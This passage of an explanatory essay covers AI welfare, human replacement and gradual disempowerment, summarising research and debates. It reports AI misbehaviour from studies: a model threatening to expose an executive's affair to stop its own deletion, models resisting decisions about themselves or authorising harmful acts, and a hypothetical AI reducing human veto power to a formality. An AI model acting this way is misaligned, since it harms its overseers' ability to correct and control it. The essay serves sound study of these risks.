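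Experts seem more confident that digital minds will be numerous than that individual ones will have an extraordinary capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and a 50% chance that someone will have created them by 2050. Assuming the first appears by 2040, the median forecasts implied that digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. But respondents expected minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity to account for only 7.5% of digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. Some thought nobody would have a commercial reason to build such minds, or that the comparison with humans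 made no sense. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important.

### What would block replacement, and at what cost

A right not to be killed would block the most direct form of replacement. On the figures above, a system that respected it would give up as much as 9,999 units of welfare for every human it spared. The right is also hard to specify. Almost any action has some chance of killing someone, so an AI with an absolute ban on such risks could do nothing, as D'Alessandro notes. Its makers could permit risks below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't help the system choose between options that all exceed it, such as a thousand deaths and extinction.

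A right not to be killed also doesn't entitle anyone to the means to live. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that treats humans and digital minds alike. If digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. Basing payments on how much each recipient would benefit would be worse for humans, since the money that keeps a person alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

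Another view gives priority to existing people. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the 10,000 units don't count while the minds that would enjoy them do not exist, so the human's 1 unit takes priority. But the same principle, applied strictly, gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It also gives the system no reason to want another generation of humans, and it stops protecting us once somebody else has created super-beneficiaries, because they then exist too. A milder version gives existing people extra weight, but on these figures their welfare would have to count more than 10,000 times as much to favor the human.

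Shulman and Bostrom prefer reserving a small share of resources for humans. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% would be an immense fortune.

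A strict maximiser would refuse to reserve even 0.01% of resources for humans. Suppose all the available resources could give humans welfare *H* or digital minds 10,000*H*. Reserving 0.01% for humans would reduce the digital minds' welfare by *H* and give humans only 0.0001*H*. The net loss would be almost *H*, the welfare humans could have had with all the resources. A system would accept the split only if it was unsure of its moral theory, wanted to avoid conflict or cared about humans for some other reason.

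The agreement would also have to remain in force after digital minds vastly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They admit that designing minds to consent may itself be wrong, but note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences.

### Virtuous and subordinate models

Experiments on today's models can show how different moral training affects obedience, though not what a benevolent superintelligence would do. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) used a method called Constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites answers to fit a written list of principles, called a constitution, and researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. Their "virtuous" constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, requires an AI to judge instructions for itself, respect itself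 and refuse degradation. Their "subordinate" constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, requires an AI to leave all ultimate goals to humans. A third, generic constitution requires helpful and harmless behaviour.

The researchers trained versions of three models, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large. They asked Mistral-7B whether it would endorse 779 statements on topics such as seeking power and escaping oversight. They also tested how it responded to harmful requests, such as for help with weapons or cybercrime. The larger models acted as office assistants with access to email. In some scenarios, the assistant learned that the company planned to replace it or restrict its powers. In others, managers told it to authorise something the company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe.

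| Model and measure | Comparison model | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: gave the risky answer about power or oversight | 32.3% | 52.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral-7B: gave a harmful response | 3.8% | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: acted against a decision about itself | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: authorised a harmful act | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-Large: acted against a decision about itself | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
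| Mistral-Large: authorised a harmful act | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The comparison for Mistral-7B is the generic model before either kind of further training, and for the larger models it is a version that the researchers trained only to be helpful.

Subordinate training made the models less likely to resist decisions about themselves, but it usually made them easier to misuse. The subordinate version of Qwen3.5-35B authorised harmful acts in 63.0% of runs, against 17.5% for the helpful-only version. In Mistral-Large, the increase was small enough to be chance. Del Pinal and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a system that follows orders against its own judgement will also follow bad orders.

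The evidence that virtue itself is dangerous is weaker. Virtuous training made Mistral-7B endorse many more risky statements, but some of these were about wanting to be more creative, which is not very worrying. The larger virtuous models acted against decisions about themselves slightly less often than the helpful-only versions did, and this measure counts polite requests to reconsider as well as blackmail. Another test supports the researchers' conclusion. When a simulated user pressed Qwen3.5-35B over several turns to give up something such as control of a process, the virtuous version scored 5.95 out of 10 for holding on, compared with 4.83 for the helpful-only version and 3.85 for the subordinate one.

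The virtuous models sometimes acted unethically. One that had been instructed to put business results ahead of ethics threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its deletion. In 48.3% of runs, the virtuous Qwen3.5-35B released a drug despite a serious safety warning.

The study's main limitation as evidence about superintelligence is that it tests the wrong kind of goodness. The virtuous constitution makes the AI's own flourishing its ultimate good, whereas an impartial system would give itself no special importance. Metzinger thinks a fully rational superintelligence would readily end its own existence if it saw good reason to. The models were also far too weak to take over anything, and a few thousand training examples may shape a much more capable system quite differently. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dispositions, not ultimate goals, and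 that a virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish. The connection between subordination and misuse seems more likely to hold in more capable systems, because obedience includes following harmful instructions.

### Benevolence, obedience or commitment to humans

An impartially benevolent superintelligence would refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also decide that other minds should have our resources. An obedient one would not replace humanity on its own initiative, though it might do great harm if the wrong person gave the orders. *Aligning to Virtues* recommends a middle course of giving AI the common-sense virtues that people want in politicians, such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness, because they are more flexible than fixed rules. The results for Aristotelian models do not settle whether this would work, because an AI with a sense of duty towards people might behave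 quite differently from one whose constitution stresses self-respect. However, an AI's kindness could extend to digital minds as easily as to humans.

Developers could instead make human survival and flourishing an explicit commitment that the system may not trade away for a larger total. They would have to decide what counts as human, including whether a digital copy of a person qualifies. They would also risk serious injustice to other minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, but ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like racial supremacy.

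D'Alessandro would still put safety ahead of morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is extreme, partly because nobody could be certain that an AI had the right moral principles. Bostrom has expressed a similar preference. Even if turning all matter into pleasure were morally best, he would set aside a small corner of the universe for humans. That corner could be given to other minds later if that turned out to be right, but humanity could not be brought back once it had been replaced.

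## How obedient AI systems could displace humans without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their civilization, and perhaps die out, even if every AI did what its owner or user asked. This could happen without anyone seizing power, if companies, governments and ordinary people kept choosing AI over other humans because it was cheaper or better. Though gradual, the process could take years rather than generations if AI keeps improving quickly.

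### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims.

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
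3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift in this way, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

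The central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Suppose a mining company runs a hospital in a remote town. Its directors may care about the miners, but the company also loses money when miners are ill. If machines take over the mine, that financial reason for running the hospital disappears, even though the directors are no crueller than before. The residents can still ask the company to keep the hospital open, but they can no longer threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the protection that comes from being needed because they have never had to live without it.

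How much protection it gives today is debatable. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument assumes institutions are now aligned well enough for people to correct them. If that assumption is wrong, the later steps and the proposed remedies need to be reconsidered. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, concedes much of this, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that human control over states is already very weak in many ways, most obviously in places like North Korea.

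North Korea's government treats people terribly even though it needs them, so being needed guarantees very little. But the government still has to keep enough farmers and soldiers alive to survive. The third claim requires only that being needed makes some difference, which it probably does.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy mostly by earning and spending. Most households live on wages, and companies compete to make what those households will buy. If AI replaces workers, less of the economy's income reaches people as wages (economists disagree about how much less), and companies have less reason to make what people want. People would also make fewer of the decisions inside companies. A purchasing manager can refuse to deal with a dangerous supplier, but that small influence disappears if an AI buys on price alone.

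Workers displaced by earlier machines could usually move to jobs that required human thought. Kulveit and colleagues call AI a "unique disruptor" because it can replace that thought too, and could therefore take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

Until recently, culture depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a story or religion that quickly ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write stories, argue about politics and keep people company. Ideas could therefore spread because AI systems keep producing them, whether or not those ideas benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-generated culture could exploit weaknesses in human psychology. Obedience does little to prevent this, because an AI that a media company tells to keep people watching is still following instructions if it finds a way to keep them watching all night.

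Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. If AI also did the work of officials and police, the state might become more efficient and still hold elections, but its laws might grow too complicated for voters to understand or change.

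People normally deal with a failure in one of these systems by using another. Voters regulate companies, and journalists expose bad governments. Kulveit and colleagues fear that failures would instead spread from one system to the next. Suppose voters want a law that requires companies to employ human staff. Companies that profit from automation can afford to lobby against it and to pay for news and entertainment that turn voters against it. If they succeed, automation makes them richer, and they can spend more on the next campaign. Giving the state more power might also backfire, because officials could use AI to enforce the new rules, and voters might then lose control of the state.

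All of these effects are plausible, but nobody has measured their strength. The argument holds only if together they are stronger than people's efforts to resist them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions, though they may become much richer. In absolute disempowerment, they also lose the ability to meet their own needs, even if the economy is producing more than ever.

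An invented example shows how people could get richer and lose influence at the same time. Suppose humans direct 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems direct the other 1%. Human-directed wealth grows by 10% a year and AI-directed wealth by 15%. The two shares are equal after *t* years, where

99 × 1.10<sup>*t*</sup> = 1 × 1.15<sup>*t*</sup>,

which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.10), or about 103 years.

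| Years from the start | Share of wealth directed by humans | Human-directed wealth, as a multiple of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 91.5% | 117 |
| 103.4 | 50% | 19,000 |
| 150 | 11.2% | 1.6 million |
| 206.7 | 1% | 361 million |

For the first fifty years, little seems wrong. At the end of that period, humans still direct more than 90% of all wealth and have over a hundred times as much as they started with. How soon AI-directed wealth catches up depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If AI-directed wealth grew by 11% a year, it would take about 508 years to equal human-directed wealth, but at 30% it would take less than 28.

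The growth rates matter less than the assumption that some wealth leaves human direction. If people directed everything that AI systems earned, the human-directed share of wealth would stay at 100% however fast those systems grew. But if 1% of human-directed wealth passed permanently to AI direction each year, that share would halve in 69 years, even if all wealth grew at the same rate.

Even if machines cannot own property and all wealth still has human owners, those owners may have no real influence over how it is used. For example, a billionaire might own shares in a fund managed by an AI, which invests in companies that also have AI managers. She is free to give instructions, but she cannot follow the reasoning behind the managers' decisions, and almost anything she changes will lower her returns. Some owners might also set up AI systems to run businesses independently and never interfere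 again.

In the same calculation, an annual tax of about 4.3% on AI-directed wealth would reduce its growth from 15% to 10% and keep the shares at 99% and 1%. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, a progressive tax on AI revenue to fund transfers to people. But people would need enough political influence to keep the tax in force, and they might be losing that influence too.

A world in which people are 361 million times richer could still be bad for them, partly because some things, such as land, cannot grow with the economy. If humans and AI systems bid for land in proportion to their wealth, people would be able to afford half of it after 103 years and 1% of it after 207. Their relative disempowerment could then become absolute, because they might have extraordinary medicine and entertainment but nowhere to live.

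Kulveit and colleagues argue that this displacement could lead to extinction. Once AI is more competitive than people in almost every role, no major institution would depend on people, and they would lose the means to direct resources. The loss would be permanent, and because it would be global, nobody outside it could help. People also need a lot of land, energy and food, which the rest of the economy could use for something else. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even basic necessities.

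The last step is the weakest. Christiano's estimate that sparing humanity would take almost none of an AI's resources applies here too, and obedient systems would have owners who wanted to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that nobody in their scenario controls the whole economy, so many people, and perhaps many AI systems, might want humanity to survive but be unable to arrange it. That is possible, but they would have to lose almost all their influence, because feeding everyone would take only a tiny part of such a rich economy.

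### Why aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that a society full of aligned AIs may not itself be aligned, because alignment "does not compose". In his view, systems that each meet an agreed standard can behave badly as a group, and a group that behaves well can still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. Developers would therefore have to establish alignment again at every level.

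Suppose two competing insurers use obedient AI systems to settle claims. Both owners would like a person to review every refusal, to be fair to customers. But reviews are slow and expensive, and customers prefer cheap insurance. The table shows the first insurer's annual profit in millions of dollars. The second insurer faces the same choice.

| First insurer's choice | Rival keeps human review | Rival drops human review |
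|---|---|---|
| Keep human review | 10 | 2 |
| Drop human review | 14 | 6 |

The first insurer makes $4 million more by dropping human review, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both drop it and make $6 million each, when they would have made $10 million each if both had kept it. Both AI systems gave accurate advice and carried out their owners' decisions, but neither owner wanted this result. A third insurer that insisted on human review would lose its customers to the other two.

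Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy, as firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that do not. They connect it to an earlier scenario called the "production web", in which automated companies trade increasingly with one another and gradually stop serving people. The insurers could avoid this outcome by making a binding agreement, or a government could require human review from both. The example shows that obedience is not enough to prevent a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Researchers do not know whether any stable arrangement would protect human values that give nobody a competitive advantage. This was one of the questions for a workshop in Berkeley in May 2026, according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*.

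The best experimental evidence on composition concerns teams whose members cooperate. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. The experiments mainly used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice and drew on real cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits. Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. The other two were software tasks, including one in which a news recommendation system could get more views by recommending misinformation.

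With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the business advice, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because they refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1 versus 0.72 for single agents.

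The transcripts suggest why. Managing agents divided each task into parts, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. An agent working alone had to think about the whole problem and always considered ethics. When agents in a team raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

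With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap for business advice fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap also nearly closed on a task about treating hospital patients, but it did not shrink on the news task. The GPT models tested mostly showed no gap. Better training can therefore help, but not reliably. Großmann acknowledges that neither this study nor the others he cites show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The teams may have only exposed faults that the agents already had.

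This outcome may not require competition or teamwork. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI, bound to protect human welfare, could rationally leave people with only formal authority. Whatever the system's goal, people's power to overrule it is an obstacle, because they might stop its plans. The system could reduce that obstacle by making the power a formality, and a welfare target would barely penalise this if people stayed comfortable. Such a system would not be fully obedient, but it might be difficult to catch, because it could carry out every order it received while making sure people never gave inconvenient ones.

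### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this picture makes people far too passive. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People would notice what was happening and argue about what it meant, and some would form opposing groups. Psychologists have also found that people often try to restore their freedom when they feel it is threatened.

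His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. People might react so strongly to the prospect of superintelligence that they change the course of AI before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

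Kulveit and colleagues address some of these objections. They argue that if people used politics and culture to protect their economic power, companies would use their growing wealth to push back. They also expect AI to make protest less effective by strengthening the security forces that face any uprising. Differences between countries may not last either. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge would be in the same position as the insurer that kept human review. How much that matters depends on whether falling behind is dangerous or only makes a country poorer, and on whether countries can agree on common rules.

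The historical examples are also less reassuring than they seem. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. A strike puts pressure on film studios because they need writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance would therefore work best early on. But in the wealth example, people would have little reason to resist in the early decades, because they are getting richer and still control nearly everything.

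Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem much less likely, but it does not show, and he does not claim, that the people who resisted would win.

A reader who commented on the online post introducing *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a different objection. The reader agreed that society serves people partly because it relies on their work, but thought power was more likely to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI, than to slip away from humanity altogether. The first possibility fits obedient AI particularly well, because an obedient system follows somebody's instructions. If a hundred people directed all the world's AI systems, humanity would still be in control in a narrow sense, but almost everyone would have lost their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki note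 that an overall measure of human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people.

### Measuring how much people hand over

People could in principle observe gradual disempowerment as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to workers and to owners of capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture they produce and how well people can still understand new laws. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still has no formal framework that clearly defines it. The paper warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

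Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, have since contributed to a narrower study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation might give someone false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement or lead to actions that did not reflect their values. In some conversations, for example, people repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

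Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. A few conversations also contained evidence of actual harm, including people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

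Two of the findings bear more directly on gradual disempowerment. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their systems to win approval, they could unintentionally encourage people to hand over more of their judgement. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of humans and AI may outcompete humans working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

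However, the study provides little evidence about the economic part of Kulveit's argument. A programmer who lets Claude write all the code has not necessarily lost any personal autonomy, so the study would usually count that conversation as harmless. But if millions of programmers do the same, companies need them less, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. A society could score very well on this measure even as its institutions stopped depending on people.

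There is less evidence about institutions. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles, and notes that a wider loss of influence is possible but has not been measured. The finding could be good news because people still oversee the work, but it could also be an early stage of losing control if supervisors approve whatever the AI produces, as many of the reviewers in Shen's software teams did. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often supervisors overrule the AI and whether companies that let them do so can stay in business.

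## Whether solving alignment would prevent human displacement

Many alignment researchers expect AI to take over most human work but doubt this would make humanity lose control of its future, provided each system did what its user wanted. They think Kulveit and colleagues have mostly described two other dangers, misaligned AI and a few people holding nearly all the power. Tom Davidson, who studies how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, argues for this view in detail in notes he calls very rough.

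### Why people might stay in charge

Davidson first argues that people who lost their wages could still get income from owning shares, land and machines, and that AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned no wages, everything they produced would go to their owners. If they did earn wages, they might be unable to save, because anyone could run more copies, and competition between copies would push their pay down towards the cost of their compute. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%.

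In an economy that produced $100 trillion a year, for example, AI systems might receive $40 trillion in wages and spend $36 trillion of it on compute. A 50% tax on the remaining $4 trillion would leave them with $2 trillion. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. The AI systems could grow their $2 trillion in the same way, but only if they were free to decide how to use it.

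Davidson also expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they would choose which AI-made films to watch. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what consumers want, and that people with almost no money already influence what some of the richest believe. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a simpler example. People who make clickbait often know that it is bad, and people who watch it often regret it, but a creator who switches to something better loses viewers, and this would still happen if every creator had an obedient AI.

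For all humans to lose power, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would have to lose it too. Davidson finds it hard to see how this could happen if AI were aligned. There are only dozens of these people, they would badly want to keep their power, and they could ask truthful superintelligent assistants where their decisions were leading. At worst, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and claim whatever those systems had won.

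Fabien Roger, another critic, lists three conditions that make total disempowerment less likely. Developers must be able to stop AI from telling serious lies, societies must withhold strong property rights from AI until it is fully aligned, and governments must not come to see a war that could destroy humanity as a good idea. One of Kulveit's co-authors largely agreed, but expected the condition about rights to fail first, because competition would push people to let AI make decisions they could not easily oversee, even if it never got formal rights.

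Davidson thinks most work on the problem can wait, because a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study it with help from far better AI. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might be impossible to reverse by the time people noticed it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious, arguing that people cannot always rely on future AI systems to handle challenges such as AI-enabled autocracy and races to grab resources in space. Waiting is also risky if resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need people.

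Davidson guesses that humans losing all power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If those outcomes had a 30% chance, this one would have a 3% chance, which is still high for a permanent loss. The comparison depends on how people group the outcomes. Another participant in the debate gave about 40% to a broad category that included gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers had taken precautions. The two may disagree less than it appears, because concentration of power could account for most of the 40%.

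### Davidson's case against his own view

Roger complained that nobody had described a concrete path on which every step was plausible and no human ended up with power. Davidson tried to describe one. His story has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are misaligned enough to spend some resources on things that nobody values. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, and adjust their beliefs to justify it. They decide that an AI is entitled to make paperclips if it wants to, or that they don't care what happens in twenty years. They also come to prefer AI that plays down what they are losing. Those who see the problem use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

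Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends. Nobody has to die for this to happen, so even powerful people have only a weak selfish reason to stop it. Those people number in the hundreds, distrust one another and cannot check one another's AI. To check whether a rival's AI would keep an agreement, a country's AI would have to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse, because it could not verify the inspecting AI either.

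A second version assumes that developers know how to fully align AI. Companies could build candid systems but sell flattering ones because customers prefer them, and might deny this even to themselves. Governments might also prefer AI that justified their decisions. A minority could still use candid AI to protect their own wealth, but they would have little influence over the outcome if they owned less than 1% of total wealth, or if a vote decided how to use the resources of space.

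Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the risk is large. AI has to be truthful where people can check its work, and he thinks this honesty might well carry over to other questions. A company's own staff would also want accurate advice, whatever its customers preferred. These arguments are more reassuring about engineering or accounting than about the political effects of automation over fifty years, because nobody can check an answer about those effects in time to use it.

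### Could AI stay half-aligned?

Davidson's first story needs AI that is aligned enough not to seek power but misaligned enough to waste the future. He doubts that AI would stay in this state for long. Companies could assign millions of superintelligent systems to alignment research, each doing more than a century's worth of human thinking every year. Systems aligned enough to do the research honestly would make the next generation better aligned, and that generation would do even better research. Less aligned systems might sabotage the work while pretending to help, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover.

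Davidson allows that an AI might care only about getting a good score on each task, so that it neither sabotaged alignment research nor really tried to help. Alignment might also get harder as AI became more intelligent and its work more complex. If MIRI's doubts about behavioural tests are right, researchers probably cannot tell good alignment work from work that merely looks good, which would weaken Davidson's argument.

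One of Kulveit's co-authors has a different worry, that developers might find a solution and not use it. If aligned systems were much slower or more expensive than the alternative, companies that used them would lose to companies that didn't. Researchers call this disadvantage an "alignment tax". The half-aligned state could then last for years even though developers knew how to end it.

### Greenblatt's argument from self-interest

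Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, claims that the problem would not be existential under "single-single alignment", where each AI serves its own user well. He argues that people would not need to cooperate, because shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power. They would ask AI how any new arrangement would affect that power, and reject arrangements that would leave them with none. He does not mind if AI makes every decision in a company, as long as humans get to spend the profits.

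One of Kulveit's co-authors answered by imagining a contest between two teams of humans and AI, in which only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The co-author predicts that Team A will win and that its humans will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt replied that keeping humans in charge would put an aligned AI at almost no disadvantage. Team B's AI could do everything that Team A's did, let its humans decide later how to use what it won, and spend a tiny part of its resources keeping them alive. He puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output today, and it would be a smaller share of a much richer economy. Team B would therefore have almost a 50% chance of winning.

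If alignment were still unsolved, Team B would have to pay for safety. In Greenblatt's example, two companies are racing, and B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends an extra month on alignment, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the alignment work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that B wins with its humans in control is

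2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a third of the original 50%. Greenblatt thinks people would have to accept a loss like this only once, because AI that was aligned well enough would improve its own alignment. His opponent expects the loss to recur. If every new generation of AI cut human influence to a third of its previous level, five generations would leave people with about 0.4% of the influence they started with.

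The co-author also explained why aligned AI might not end the problem. An aligned AI might tell its user that it could build a more powerful successor that would beat the user's rivals but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who expected to lose otherwise might well accept, and an obedient AI would then build it. If users accepted the same odds with every generation, the chance that all the successors were aligned would fall to about 48% after seven generations (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Greenblatt accepts that AI might fail to align its successors, but he counts this as part of the one-time loss. Who is right depends on whether each generation makes the next one safer to build, and nobody has evidence about that from systems this capable.

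Greenblatt expects some humans to keep control and thinks they could cheaply support everyone else, but he says the typical person should not find this reassuring. He worries about people using AI to seize power. He also thinks it is plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition, even if misalignment were not a concern.

### Who would ask, and what could the AI say?

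Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI for advice and change course if the answer was bad. Kulveit asked who "we" were. In his experience, presidents and chief executives often serve the institutions they lead more than they direct them, and he expects an institution's AI to serve the institution too. An AI that served the US government as a whole might leave officials approving decisions they had not really made. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson wonders why officials in the first case would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals.

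Kulveit compares such officials to the British monarch. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The comparison shows that someone can hold formal power with little real control, but the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

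Good advice might also be useless to the person who receives it. Kulveit imagines an AI telling a user that humans are indeed losing control and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. The AI then declines to help, because destabilising the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. Duvenaud similarly told 80,000 Hours that everyone agrees AI should not help terrorists, but a government could extend the same restrictions to organising an effective protest. Officials might then have AI that did whatever they asked, while the public got "hobbled civilian versions". Even so, he called good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope.

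People can also ignore advice. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a "law of conservation of wisdom", according to which an AI that serves people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. His example is Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. Byrnes thinks they would all have warned against the policy, and he sees no reason to expect that AI advisers would have changed the outcome.

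One reply is that people who ignored good advice would lose influence to people who took it. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would not disappear. This reasoning works for investing, where one person can profit from good advice while everyone else ignores it, but not for treaties. If half the relevant governments let AI negotiate limits on an arms race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

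### AI diplomats in an arms race

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent its worst misuse. In the second, they have to stop competition from making them hand everything over to AI. He thinks limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development, and he doubts that countries could agree on limits if they cannot agree on a pause.

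In a discussion of this review, one of Kulveit's co-authors said the disagreement with Greenblatt depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together". The co-author suspects, but is not certain, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve them.

One example is a group of states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make binding threats, since a state that has irrevocably committed to fight unless it gets its way can force the others to give in, provided they haven't made the same commitment. States with less sophisticated diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. Even states that all wanted peace could disagree about how to divide the benefits. *Human Empowerment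 in an AI Society* distinguishes this kind of outcome, in which every actor loses influence at once, from one in which a few actors take power from the rest.

Davidson expects cooperation because the same leaders would face the same choice many times and could punish cheating. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Each year, two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 4. Both states value each year 90% as much as the year before.

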